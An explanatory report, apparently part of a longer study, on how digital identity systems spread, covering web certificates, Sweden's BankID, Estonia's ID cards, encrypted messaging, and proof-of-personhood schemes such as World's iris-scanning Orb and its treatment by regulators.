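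Anna sees none of this. The browser maker has already decided who can be trusted to vouch for a key, a decision that PGP's web of trust left to her.

Most certificates prove that the holder controls the domain, but not who the holder is. To get one, the site's owner typically puts a random code from the certificate authority at a particular address on the site, and the authority looks for it there. Software can do both steps in seconds.

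### The DigiNotar break-in

Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and almost any of them can sign a certificate for any site. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one that worked for all of Google's sites. Somebody used it to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had probably been exposed.

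DigiNotar had noticed the break-in in July and kept quiet. The public found out in late August, after an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites could use. Browser makers soon removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities, and it went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government, whose websites relied on DigiNotar, had to take over its operations and find replacements.

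Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each new certificate to the logs and gets back signed receipts, and Chrome rejects certificates that come without them. The logs use Merkle trees, as Keybase did, so an operator can't secretly remove an entry. An intruder can still get a false certificate for Google, but using it against Chrome users leaves a public record that Google can find.

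Logs only help if somebody checks them, though. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, a large network company, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the logs, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025, and Cloudflare admitted that its own monitoring had missed them.

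Certificate authorities also face a harsher penalty than phone companies. Phone companies that signed illegal calls mostly kept their signing rights, but an authority that browsers stop trusting has nothing left to sell. In 2018 Chrome stopped trusting Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, after it issued certificates carelessly. Browser makers can also change the rules for everybody at short notice. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome would stop trusting one common type of authority key from 15 March 2027. Sites that depend on such a key have about three months to get a new certificate before Chrome starts showing their visitors a full-page warning.

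### From a minority of pages to nearly all

Before 2015, getting a certificate was mostly a complicated manual job and often expensive, and many site owners didn't see why they needed one, according to Let's Encrypt's slides for a 2025 developers' conference. About 39 per cent of page loads used HTTPS.

Let's Encrypt issued its first publicly trusted certificate in September 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the site's server requests and renews them automatically. Five sponsors paid to get it started. They were the Firefox maker Mozilla, the network companies Cisco and Akamai, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and IdenTrust, an established certificate authority. A new authority would normally have had to wait years for browsers to trust it, but IdenTrust signed Let's Encrypt's key with its own, so most browsers accepted the new certificates from the first day.

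Many site owners did not have to install the software, because Squarespace and Shopify, which host websites and online shops, built Let's Encrypt into their services and got certificates for their customers. By 2025, Let's Encrypt served more than 700 million websites, according to its director (Aas, 2025, *A Note from our Executive Director*).

Browser makers meanwhile made it awkward for sites to go without encryption. From July 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". Since October 2026 it has asked users for permission before making an insecure connection. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that they made this change because people often overlook the label and it appears only after the browser has made the insecure connection.

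*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the encrypted share of pages opened in Chrome at 30 to 45 per cent in 2015 and 95 to 99 per cent around 2020, with little change since. Let's Encrypt reports lower figures for Firefox, with a rise from below 30 per cent to around 80 per cent worldwide and close to 95 per cent in the United States. Office networks and home devices probably account for a good part of the pages that are still unencrypted. On Linux computers, Chrome's share rises from 84 to 97 per cent when such private sites are left out. Warning users about unencrypted pages would have been unbearable in 2015, but in the paper's trial, which left out private networks and sites that users had recently visited, the typical user saw fewer than one warning a week.

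It's hard to divide the credit between free certificates and pressure from browsers, since they came at about the same time. Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in 2013 had also given companies a reason to encrypt. Aas claims only that Let's Encrypt played a leading role.

But the web had a big advantage over blockchain identity from the start. Browsers had been able to check certificates since the 1990s, so a site that got one could use it with nearly every visitor that day, without waiting for anyone else.

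### Criminals have certificates too

Anyone who controls a domain can get a certificate, including people who register a misspelt version of a bank's address, so a private connection can still lead to a fraudulent site. According to the security firm PhishLabs, about 84 per cent of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, used HTTPS by the end of 2020.

In Google's 2021 research, only 11 per cent of participants correctly understood what the padlock beside a website's address meant. Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral icon in 2023, partly because many people wrongly took it as a sign that a site was trustworthy.

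Certificate authorities had been selling extended validation (EV) certificates, which were supposed to help with this. They charged more for them and spent days or weeks confirming that a legally registered company ran the site. Browsers then showed the company's name beside the address, and customers were supposed to become suspicious if it was missing.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people behaved differently when Chrome showed the company name from a site's extended validation (EV) certificate. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid these names from 1 per cent of its users, who were compared with another 1 per cent who could still see the names. Each group contained millions of browsers. On sites with EV certificates, users submitted a form on 43.49 per cent of visits without the name and 43.45 per cent with it. They were also about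 as likely to let Chrome fill in their credit card details. The one clear difference was that people clicked that spot more often when the name was shown, possibly by accident.

The sites in this experiment were genuine, so carrying on harmed nobody. The experiment shows how people would probably react to a perfect copy of a site, and a missing name might still help someone who already finds the address odd. But a survey by the same researchers gave little reason to expect much help. They showed 1,242 people in America and Britain a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC, sometimes with the wrong country beside the company's name. No more than 8 per cent of any group mentioned the country, and showing the wrong one made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in.

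The names were also less informative than they looked. Browsers showed the budgeting site mint.com as "Intuit Inc." In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and got an EV certificate that browsers displayed much like the well-known payments company's. Even a correct name was never meant to guarantee that a business was honest.

In August 2019, Chrome and Firefox both announced that they would stop showing the company names that extended validation (EV) certificates had put beside the address. Hunt explains in *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong* that EV certificates still work, but without the display that had set them apart. Ordinary certificates have fared better, largely because the browser can check control of a domain by itself, while EV relied on users to notice when the company name was missing.

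### Why nearly every Swede has a BankID

BankID identifies people by name, so a narrow claim can't explain its success. The usual figure for its reach, 99.7 per cent of Swedish adults, comes from Jonas Brännvall, who runs its expansion abroad. In Jones's *Jonas Brännvall*, a podcast transcript, he says that the figure applies to people aged roughly 18 to 65, and he puts BankID's reach among older people at about 85 per cent.

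In 2001 the Swedish government decided to buy digital identification from private issuers instead of building its own. A group of banks formed a company to run BankID in 2002, and the first customer used it the next year. Banks were well placed to do this because they had already checked their customers' identities and needed a safe way to let them log in. The historical study *Bank Identity* traces their dominant role in Swedish identification back to the early 1960s. According to BankID's website, services that accept BankID commonly pay by the number of identifications and signatures. Public bodies pay a fixed price for each.

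People signed up for BankID because they could soon do something useful with it. Brännvall recalls a campaign from around 2004 that promised Swedes their tax refunds before midsummer, the country's favourite holiday, if they signed their returns digitally. In 2012 the banks launched Swish, an app for sending money to friends that used BankID to confirm payments. He guesses that the market tipped when about 40 per cent of adults had a BankID, after which smaller services rushed to accept it. In the made-up example about banks and credentials, a business with 125,000 customers would break even at 40 per cent.

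The services had good reasons to pay. Brännvall estimates that BankID cuts the cost of checking a new bank customer to a tenth or less, and people are less likely to give up halfway through signing up. Other companies make money by connecting services to BankID. About 7,500 services accepted it by early 2025, up from around 4,000 three years before. Swedes used BankID 7.9 billion times in 2025, according to Realtid's *Fiasko hotar statens utmanare till Bank-id* (2026). *I morgon kommer nytt alternativ till Bank-id* (Habbe, 2026) reports 8.8 million users, which works out to about 900 uses per user a year.

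Eaton, Hedman and Medaglia (2018) report in *Three Different Ways to Skin a Cat* that the Danish state launched a digital signature in 2003 through the national telephone company. By 2007 only about 250,000 people used it, while the banks' separate login had 2.2 million users. People found the state's version hard to install and saw little benefit in it. The state then worked with the banks on a new system called NemID, which had 3.5 million users by March 2011.

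Sweden may be about to repeat the Danish experiment. On 1 December 2026 it launched a state identity, SverigeID, the only one in the country that meets the highest official security level. Teige (2026) reports in *Sweden Adds a State Digital ID* that it at first gave access only to the police's own portal. Private companies can't yet connect to it through the state's system, and banks have no general duty to accept it. The tax agency expects to need two years to connect in the way the government wants, but says it would need only a couple of weeks if it could use its own equipment. A few days after its launch, it's far too soon to call SverigeID a failure, but better security alone clearly won't get it accepted.

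### Who BankID leaves out, and how thieves use it

To get a BankID, people need a Swedish personal number and an account at one of the larger banks. The *Payments Report 2026* from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, lists new arrivals, people with intellectual disabilities and people without a Swedish bank account among those who lack a BankID or struggle to get one. This becomes a bigger problem for them as more services require BankID. A bank can also block a customer's BankID if it detects fraud, which locks that person out of thousands of other services. The Riksbank wants a state alternative partly because so many people depend on a single commercial operator.

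Thieves seldom attack BankID's cryptography. In a typical fraud, a man phones an elderly customer, says he is from her bank's security department and asks her to identify herself with BankID. But he has started a login or payment in her name, and her approval completes it. BankID has made this harder by requiring people to scan a moving code on the screen where the login began, though a persuasive caller can sometimes get round that. Brännvall calls people the weakest link and says that fraudsters have the most success with the elderly. Police who analysed about 5,000 reported phone frauds around Stockholm found that callers deliberately picked older women in wealthy areas (Staunstrup, 2026, *Kartlagda i förväg*).

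In the podcast, the host quoted a fraud rate of 0.00042 per cent, which Brännvall didn't confirm. If the rate is right and covers all uses, it still amounts to about 33,000 frauds a year, because people use the system billions of times.

### How Estonia dealt with 750,000 flawed cards

Estonia, which issued Mart Tamm's identity card, has issued such cards since 2002 and made them compulsory. Few Estonians used the digital functions in the first years. Tallinn and Tartu helped increase use by selling electronic bus tickets linked to the card, and banks later lowered the limits on transfers made with older, weaker methods.

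In August 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic warned Estonia about a flaw in the chip in its ID cards. The chip made each key pair from two very large prime numbers. Their product was part of the public key, and the system was safe as long as nobody could work out the two primes. But to save time, the chip chose primes with a particular structure, which made them much easier to find. Breaking one card would still have cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing. However, about 750,000 cards had the flaw, in a country of 1.3 million people, and a thief who broke one could have signed contracts in its owner's name.

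The government announced the problem within about a week and closed the public directory of card keys so attackers could not easily collect them. Engineers prepared an update that made the same chips use a different kind of key, and cardholders could install it from home or at a police office. On 3 November the state suspended the digital functions of the cards that still had the flaw. Many people could switch to Mobile-ID, which uses a phone's SIM card and didn't have the problem. By the end of March 2018 owners had updated nearly 500,000 cards, including the great majority of those in regular digital use. Nobody has found a case of a thief exploiting the flaw.

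The same chip design had produced weak keys for some PGP users, who kept them on small hardware devices. No office could suspend those keys or call in their owners. Each owner had to hear about the flaw, make a new key, and persuade everyone else to use it. Estonia's card was no better protected against such a flaw than PGP was, but Estonia had a police force and a population register to support the card.

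### Encryption without keys to manage

In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for its billion users. Most of them only installed an update. The app creates and fetches keys automatically, as Proton's email service does, so users can't choose the wrong one.

As with Proton, users rely on the company to supply the right keys. Two people can check their keys by comparing a long number in the app, but few do, just as few people took up key signing. In 2016, Svenja Schröder and colleagues asked 28 computer science students to do a similar check in Signal, a similar app, and 21 failed. WhatsApp and Apple have since added public records of keys that the software can check automatically, an approach similar to Keybase's.

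Someone who loses a phone gets the number back from the phone company and starts again with a new key, though old messages may be lost. This makes recovery easy for nearly everybody, but a thief who tricks the phone company into transferring the number can use the same process to take over the account.

Encrypted messaging protects people from eavesdroppers but does little to protect them from each other. WhatsApp's encryption worked for scammers too, and the company closed 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025.

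### What the successes have in common

| | What it establishes | Who spread it | What a fraudster can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | The site controls this domain | Browser makers, hosting companies, Let's Encrypt | Register a misleading domain |
| BankID | This is a particular bank customer | Banks, the tax agency | Talk someone into approving a payment |
| Estonia's ID card | This is a particular resident | The state, later the banks | Talk someone into revealing PIN codes |
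| Encrypted messaging | Only the people in the chat can read it | App makers | Write from a genuine account |

In all four cases, the organisations that spread the technology could reach huge numbers of people at once, and they benefited from spreading it or had a public duty to. The technology was useful before everybody had it, and users rarely had to understand it. When a key was lost or a chip was faulty, somebody had the authority to fix the problem.

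Four successes can't prove that these conditions are necessary, and three of the four might owe something to luck or local circumstances. Sweden and Estonia are small, well-run countries with good population registers. Brännvall often hears from foreigners that they would never trust their own banks with this. Comparing the successes with failures is more informative. Denmark's first digital signature had the state behind it but gave people little reason to use it. EV certificates had the support of every major browser but depended on users to pay attention.

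Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules for technological fixes explain part of the pattern. Web encryption satisfies all of them. It directly stops whoever runs the café's wifi from reading Anna's password, engineers can measure how many connections use it, and they have been improving the same basic protocol since the 1990s. EV breaks the first rule, because whether it prevented a fraud depended on what the customer noticed. BankID and the Estonian card work well against forged logins but poorly against a persuasive phone call.

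But while the rules are a fair guide to whether a technology will solve a problem once people are using it, they are much less help in predicting whether people will use it. PGP's encryption satisfies the rules about as well as WhatsApp's does, though far fewer people use it. Denmark's unpopular signature likewise satisfies them about as well as the banks' popular login.

### Were these single technologies?

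WhatsApp comes closest to the kind of fix Weinberg had in mind. One company changed its software, and a billion people got protection from eavesdropping without changing their habits. But WhatsApp still identified people by their phone numbers and relied on phone companies to restore lost ones.

The other three combined technologies with institutions, most of which were much older than the technologies. BankID relies on a national register and on banks that already knew their customers. Estonia could repair its cards because people could go to a police office and prove who they were without the cards. Sovrin, by contrast, had to build its institution and its technology at the same time, and it ran out of money before many people needed either.

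Web certificates are the exception, because the institution that polices them developed alongside the web, though slowly. Netscape added certificates to its browser in the mid-1990s. When the certificate authority DigiNotar failed in 2011, browser makers still had no public record of the certificates that authorities were signing, and Chrome didn't require every new certificate to be publicly recorded until 2018.

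## How does proof of personhood work, and how far has it got?

Anna's browser can use a web certificate to check which site it has reached, but the site can't check whether Anna is a person. That mattered less when software was bad at imitating people. AI systems can now write posts, hold conversations and appear on video calls, so human-like behaviour is poor evidence that a human runs an account.

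Proof of personhood would let people show that they are human and hold no other account on the site. The cryptography for doing this privately already exists. Enrolment is harder, because somebody has to meet each person and check that they haven't enrolled before. The best-known attempt is World, which scans people's irises and has paid many of them to take part. Regulators in Hong Kong, Kenya and the Philippines objected. By late 2026, World was selling its checks to employers.

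### Bots, crawlers and deepfakes

Bots produced more than 53 per cent of web traffic in 2025, up from 51 per cent the year before, according to Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026*. Imperva sells bot protection, but Cloudflare's figures are similar. According to IBM's *The web's top user?*, Cloudflare's chief executive announced in June 2026 that bots were making 57.6 per cent of web requests. He had not expected them to overtake people until 2027.

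Much of this software doesn't impersonate people. In the Cloudflare data reported in PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds*, crawlers collecting material to train AI models apparently make about half of the automated requests, and search engines' crawlers another tenth. Imperva's report classes 40 per cent of all traffic as "bad bots", according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*, but Imperva also concedes that legitimate and malicious automation are hard to tell apart. Traffic is also a poor guide to fake accounts, because a crawler may fetch a million pages in a day while a fake reviewer posts twice.

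Figures for fraud are no more reliable. Zoom (2026) cites a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that American losses from AI-enabled fraud could grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027, but it did so while announcing a product to combat such fraud. Still, individual cases show that the danger is real. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person.

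Adler and colleagues argue more generally that people have run fake accounts for decades, but doing it well took human labour, which limited how many they could run. Suppose a fraudster pays a writer $10 an hour, and the writer produces 40 convincing posts in that time. Each post costs 25 cents, so $1,000 buys 4,000. If an AI model can write one for a tenth of a cent, the same money buys a million.

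The usual defences don't help much. AI can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and it can fake the selfies that some services ask for. Fees exclude poor people as well as fraudsters, and Keybase found that people can easily rent phone numbers. Adler and colleagues worried that websites would fall back on checking everyone's legal identity, which could leave a record of everything each person does online.

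### One secret, many pseudonyms

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials as a more private alternative, with two requirements. An issuer may give each person only one credential. The holder must have a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody should be able to link these pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

This seems to ask for a contradiction, since a forum that doesn't know who Anna is must still notice if she signs up twice. A hash function can do it. Keybase used hashes to detect changes to its records, and they have another useful property, which is that nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to a long random input. Anna's phone keeps such a number as a secret and calculates, for each service,

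pseudonym = H(secret, name of the service)

where H is the hash function. The result might begin with 7f3a at the forum and c90e at the rental site. If Anna tries to join the forum again, her phone produces 7f3a again, and the forum sees that it already has this member. But someone who knows her as c90e at the rental site can't find her on the forum, because connecting the two pseudonyms would take the secret.

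The secret has to be long. If it were a 12-digit number, like an Aadhaar number, a computer testing a billion numbers a second could try them all in under 17 minutes. Trying every 77-digit number would take the same computer far longer than the age of the universe.

The formula alone doesn't stop Anna from inventing a thousand secrets and joining the forum a thousand times. The forum also needs to know that her secret belongs to a credential, and one common design works like this:

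1. Anna's phone chooses the secret and sends the issuer only its hash.
2. The issuer checks that Anna is a person without a credential and adds the hash to a public list.
3. When she joins the forum, her phone sends the pseudonym, along with a proof that it was made from a secret whose hash is on the list.
4. The forum checks the proof and makes sure that no existing member has the same pseudonym.

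The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a well-known illustration, Anna has a red ball and a green ball and wants to convince her colour-blind friend Bea, who can't tell them apart, that the colours differ. Bea hides the balls behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna then says whether Bea swapped them. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so repeating the test soon convinces Bea, but she still doesn't know which ball is red. Similarly, the forum can verify that Anna is on the list without learning which entry is hers. The issuer knows which entry is hers but not her secret, so it can't calculate her pseudonyms.

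The scheme protects only the pseudonym. Anna can still give herself away by using the same email address at both sites or by mentioning her job.

Lost phones are also a problem. Suppose the forum bans Anna for abuse, and she tells the issuer that she has lost her phone. If the issuer accepts a new secret from her, she gets a new pseudonym and can rejoin the forum. The issuer can't warn the forum, because it doesn't know her old pseudonym. If the issuer refuses such requests, people who really have lost their phones can never get another credential. Issuers could limit how often people may replace a secret, but a banned user could still rejoin a few times.

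### What the credential can and can't do

Tamm's cousin wrote twelve reviews of the flat from twelve email addresses. If the rental site required a personhood credential from a single issuer, he could post only one review himself and would need eleven other people to post the rest. Adler and colleagues expect credentials to work the same way against fake people and networks of bots, and a site could also limit bots by capping the number of actions per credential. As a third use, they suggest that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online for somebody, could use a credential to show that it acts for a real person.

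The credential doesn't show that a person wrote anything. Anna could let an AI model write all her posts and still be a verified human member of the forum. The credential does limit her to one verified account, which helps against mass deception but not against a single convincing liar. She could also lend or sell her credential.

The proposal relies on two things that Adler and colleagues thought AI systems could not do: pass as a person offline and break state-of-the-art cryptography. Enrolment therefore needs some physical step, such as turning up in person. The cryptography may not stay secure indefinitely, so an issuer needs a way to replace it, as Estonia did with its flawed cards.

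Adler and colleagues concede that credentials could do harm. People without one might lose access to services, and people who doubted its privacy might speak less freely. Issuers and websites would gain power over users, and parts of the system could fail or be attacked. Nearly all of these dangers depend on who issues the credential and how the issuer treats people. They are hard to assess because Adler and colleagues deliberately avoid recommending a particular design. One of their examples is a state that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number, without using biometrics.

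Two of the three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World. The paper's proposal doesn't require biometrics and favours having several issuers, so the paper isn't an advertisement for World. But World has tried harder than any other project to carry out something like the proposal.

### How World checks that someone is new

Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, built the Orb, a metal sphere about the size of a football.

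1. She installs an app, which creates her secret.
2. The Orb photographs her face and both irises and checks that it is looking at a living person.
3. Software turns the pattern of each iris into an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros.
4. World compares her code with those of everyone who has enrolled before.
5. If it finds no match, World registers her, and her phone can start making proofs for other services.

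The fourth step is deduplication, as in Aadhaar. Codes from two different eyes differ in about half of their digits, much as two series of coin tosses would. Two codes from the same eye differ in far fewer digits, and reflections, eyelids and blur cause most of those differences. Systems based on Daugman's method typically treat two codes as a match when fewer than about a third of the digits differ.

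World, like Aadhaar, has to keep something to compare newcomers with, although Fortune's *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Jeff John Roberts, 2026) repeats the claim that World doesn't create a central database of individuals. Since 2024, World has split each iris code into pieces held by separate organisations. To split the number 12 between two computers, for instance, one can give the first a random number, such as 45, and the second −33. Neither number reveals anything on its own, but together they add up to 12. The computers can compare codes by exchanging calculations on their pieces, so none of them sees a whole code.

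Splitting iris data among several organisations is safer than keeping it all in one file, because a thief would have to break into several of them. But people must still trust those organisations not to put the pieces back together.

### Tokens for scans

World, originally called Worldcoin, gave a new cryptocurrency, WLD, to people who had their eyes scanned. The payment helped with the standstill that had held back Sovrin, because someone who gets $50 for a scan has a reason to enrol even if no website ever uses the result. World created the tokens itself, so paying in them cost it much less cash than paying in dollars would have.

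By late 2025 World had verified roughly 17 million people. Apart from those that hid the technology inside an email or messaging app, no earlier project in this report enrolled nearly as many people without a government or bank behind it. But World was aiming for a billion, and in April 2026 Axios judged that it had struggled to win over everyday internet users (*Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026).

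The number who enrolled also probably overstates interest in the credential. In *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, Torpey (2026) recalls complaining in 2021 that people who got the tokens would immediately sell them. If he was right, many of the 17 million wanted the money and may have no use for proof that they are human. Stellar's giveaway on Keybase had the same weakness, although World's iris check made it much harder for one person to collect twice.

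### What the regulators found

Kenya's data protection office discovered in March 2022 that Tools for Humanity was collecting sensitive data from residents and sending it abroad. In June it told the company to restrict this work for 60 days or until it showed a clear legal basis. The company paused its Orb sign-ups, but in September its lawyers wrote that it would go ahead with processing the data. More than 350,000 Kenyans had signed up by August 2023, according to Silicon Africa's *Kenyan High Court Instructs Worldcoin to Delete the Biometric Data*. The government suspended the project that month.

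Several civil-society groups then sued, putting the value of the tokens that people received at about $50. On 5 May 2025, in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Aburili of the High Court of Kenya ruled that the companies had broken the data protection law and violated Kenyans' constitutional right to privacy. They had begun scanning without valid registration and had not carried out the required risk assessment. Users' consent was "neither free, specific, nor informed", partly because local agents had often installed the app and accepted the terms for them.

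The companies replied that people had taken part voluntarily and with full information, that nobody had exchanged ordinary money for data, and that they had submitted a risk assessment in 2022. They also argued that the groups should have complained to the data protection office first. A few months earlier, Kenya's chief prosecutor had closed a police inquiry without further action, according to The Standard's *Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data*.

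Aburili gave the companies seven days to erase the Kenyan data under the data protection office's supervision. Katiba Institute, one of the groups that sued, later welcomed the deletion. The ruling bans iris scanning in Kenya only when it is done without an adequate risk assessment or with consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency.

Staff from Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the PCPD, made ten undercover visits to World's six sites in the city and then returned with court warrants. PCPD's *The Operation of the Worldcoin Project in Hong Kong*, published in May 2024, reports that World had scanned the faces and irises of 8,302 people. The privacy notice and consent form were not available in Chinese. Staff at the Orbs didn't explain the risks, answer questions or check that people were at least 18. The commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in Hong Kong.

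The Philippine privacy commission reached similar conclusions in an order dated 23 September 2025, which became public in October. World had launched there in February and had already enrolled millions of people, according to Context.ph's *Altman-backed program appeals NPC ban on identity project*. BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH* quotes extensively from the 66-page order. The commission objected that World showed people a technical, 29-page privacy notice just before the scan, and that its payments put them under "undue financial pressure". One user swore to having registered only for the money.

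World's local operator, Ryuji Wolf, called the order a "surprising reversal" by a commission that had recently changed its leadership. He said the company had worked closely with regulators, had complied fully with the law and would ask the commission to reconsider.

Both Asian regulators also thought World collected more than it needed, because staff at an Orb could see for themselves that a visitor was human. Staff could not tell, however, whether the visitor had already enrolled in another city, and World scans irises mainly to find that out. The regulators had a stronger case if a less intrusive method could also have caught duplicates. Hong Kong already issues its residents identity cards, and a proof-of-personhood issuer could have checked those.

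The regulators were more persuasive about storage. World's representatives said that the Orb deleted images within seconds, but the Philippine commission found no technical proof of this and pointed to a consent form that allowed the company to keep image data for up to ten years. The PCPD also objected to a ten-year limit, which World said it needed to train AI models for the verification process. World warned in its Hong Kong form that the system might wrongly conclude that someone had already signed up, but it offered no way to report such a mistake, and scanning the person's eyes again would presumably give the same result.

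### Can people freely sell a scan?

In the Philippines, World offered between 2,000 pesos and about 5,600 pesos' worth of tokens, according to Ronda (2025), in *NPC halts TFH biometrics collection*. That is about three to eight days' pay at Manila's minimum wage of 695 pesos a day. The sum could matter a good deal to someone behind on the rent, though it would hardly tempt a lawyer. A payment brings in new users only if it changes their minds, so the more people it recruits, the easier it is to argue that their consent wasn't free.

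The argument that payment undermines consent can go too far. People take unpleasant jobs and join medical trials for money, and the law doesn't usually treat their agreement as worthless. Refusing to let a poor person sell a scan also leaves her without the money. Aburili's reasoning is rather weak here, because she concludes that people had not agreed freely from the observation that tokens might make them feel they had to agree. India's decision to make subsidised food depend on Aadhaar put people under much more pressure than World did, although Parliament had passed a law for this and Indians could challenge it in their own courts.

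The case against World is much stronger on whether users understand the terms. Someone who does may reasonably decide that $50 is a fair price, but not if the consent form is in a foreign language or an agent taps "accept" for them. The sale is also harder to undo than taking a bad job, because a user can't replace an iris if its image leaks.

World could fix the missing explanations fairly easily. It would have more trouble replacing the payments, at least until enough services accept World ID that people want one without being paid.

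### From tokens to employers

Payment in tokens also becomes less attractive when the token loses value. Torpey reports that by October 2026 WLD had fallen about 95 per cent from its peak. Tools for Humanity had told its staff about layoffs in an internal email in June, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026).

World can still raise money. It sold $135 million of tokens in May 2025 and another $52.5 million in July 2026. The July buyers included Pantera Capital, Bain Capital Crypto and Susquehanna Crypto, and they cannot resell their tokens for 12 months (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*).

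In April 2026 World announced new or expanded integrations with Zoom, Tinder, Shopify, the electronic-signature company DocuSign, the login company Okta and the investment firm VanEck. An integration makes World ID available on a service but isn't evidence that many people use it there. In October World released a separate World ID app in more than 150 countries, but people still have to find an Orb before they can prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

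The earlier made-up example of a bank helps explain why World went after such large companies. Seventeen million people are about 0.2 per cent of humanity. If connecting to World ID costs $100,000 and saves $2 for each customer who has one, a service with an average mix of customers needs 25 million of them to break even. It would need fewer in countries where World has enrolled a larger share of people. An employer doesn't depend on how many people World has already enrolled, because it can get nearly all its staff to enrol by putting an Orb in the office.

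World offers this to employers. World ID for Zoom became generally available to business customers on 18 October 2026, and World promises in its sales material to set up an Orb at the client's office. Tools for Humanity's chief executive presented the product at a financial technology conference as part of a set of tools for banks. The named customers included no banks, and the partners were still exploring the technology, according to a report that Torpey cites. The first firms to try it included Bain Capital, Pantera and VanEck Funds. Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm had bought WLD, so their interest is weak evidence that other firms will want the product.

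Employers who install Orbs at work may face the same legal problem over consent as the tokens raised. European data protection authorities consider that employees can rarely give free consent to their employer, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. A worker may find it harder to refuse a scan in the office lobby than a passer-by in Manila did.

### What the badge on Zoom proves

When Anna verifies herself for a Zoom call, software compares three pictures of her face. One is the photograph the Orb took when she enrolled, which her phone stores with a digital signature so that nobody can swap it. The second is a selfie she takes in World's app, and the third is a frame from her Zoom video. If all three match, everyone in the call sees a badge on her video. ITPro's *Zoom launches new verification features to tackle AI impersonation* quotes Zoom as saying that the comparison happens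 on the user's device and that other participants receive no personal data. Hosts can keep people in a waiting room until they pass the check, or ask for one during the call.

This should work well against the kind of fraud that Arup suffered. Suppose a criminal joins a call with a deepfake of Bea, the finance director. The face in his video is hers, but his selfie and Orb photograph show his own, so the match fails and he gets no badge. Some colleagues may not notice that it's missing, just as shoppers paid no attention to the company names that browsers used to display, but the waiting room keeps him out without relying on them.

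The iris scan adds little here. World needs it to stop people from enrolling twice, but Bea's colleagues only want to know whether the face on the screen is real, and a trustworthy earlier photograph is enough to check that. A company already has photographs of its own staff, so World's check is most useful with outsiders.

Roberts writes that the badge signals that people are human and "that they are the person who they claim to be". The face match doesn't establish the second part. World doesn't record Anna's name when she visits an Orb, and Wolf told Filipinos that the system "does not identify individuals". The name on a Zoom call comes from the Zoom account. If the criminal drops the deepfake and shows his own face, but uses the name of an auditor nobody at the company has met, all three pictures match and he gets the badge. He is in much the same position as a robocaller who rents a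 number honestly and gets an A.

The badge also stays on the account for 24 hours after a successful match by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days. Someone who gets into Anna's Zoom account on the 29th day might appear with her badge, and a criminal who passed with his own face in the morning might switch on a deepfake in the afternoon. A new check would catch both of them, but only if somebody requests it.

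An employer can supply the missing name by giving Zoom accounts only to its employees and controlling the display names. The badge then shows Bea's colleagues that they are seeing a real person, and the company vouches that the account belongs to Bea.

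## What stops people from renting out their proof of being human?

If Bea let a stranger post with her credential for $20 a month, a forum that knows her only by a pseudonym wouldn't notice, though an employer would probably notice if a stranger came to a meeting in her place. Researchers use the term "puppeteering" for controlling the accounts of real, verified people, usually by paying them to pass the checks.

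The best evidence on renting out proof of being human comes from Idena, a blockchain project that tried to limit each person to one account. Idena seems to have kept bots out for almost three years, and it made accounts hard to sell. By May 2022, however, 23 operators controlled at least 40 per cent of its accounts, apparently by hiring the people behind them. The iris scans used by World, another identity project, are better at catching someone who enrols twice, but they can't show who is directing a person after enrolment.

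### Six puzzles in two minutes

Idena opened in August 2019. Every one to three weeks, all its users logged on at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles made by other users. Each puzzle showed four pictures in two orders, and only one order formed a story. In one example, someone takes flour, mixes it with other ingredients, fries the dough and ends up with pancakes.

The test comes close to meeting two of the conditions that Douceur thought unrealistic for a large network, because everybody takes it at once and people's minds differ less in speed than their computers do. In *Compressed to 0*, a study of the project up to May 2022, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman report that a quick solver might keep up two accounts, or very rarely three. They based that limit on anecdotes, but nobody could have kept up fifty.

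Verified users earned Idena's tokens in roughly equal amounts. Half the rewards came from the puzzle sessions and half from running a node, the software that kept the blockchain going. The designers wanted each person to have one vote and one reward, which would serve as a small basic income for being human.

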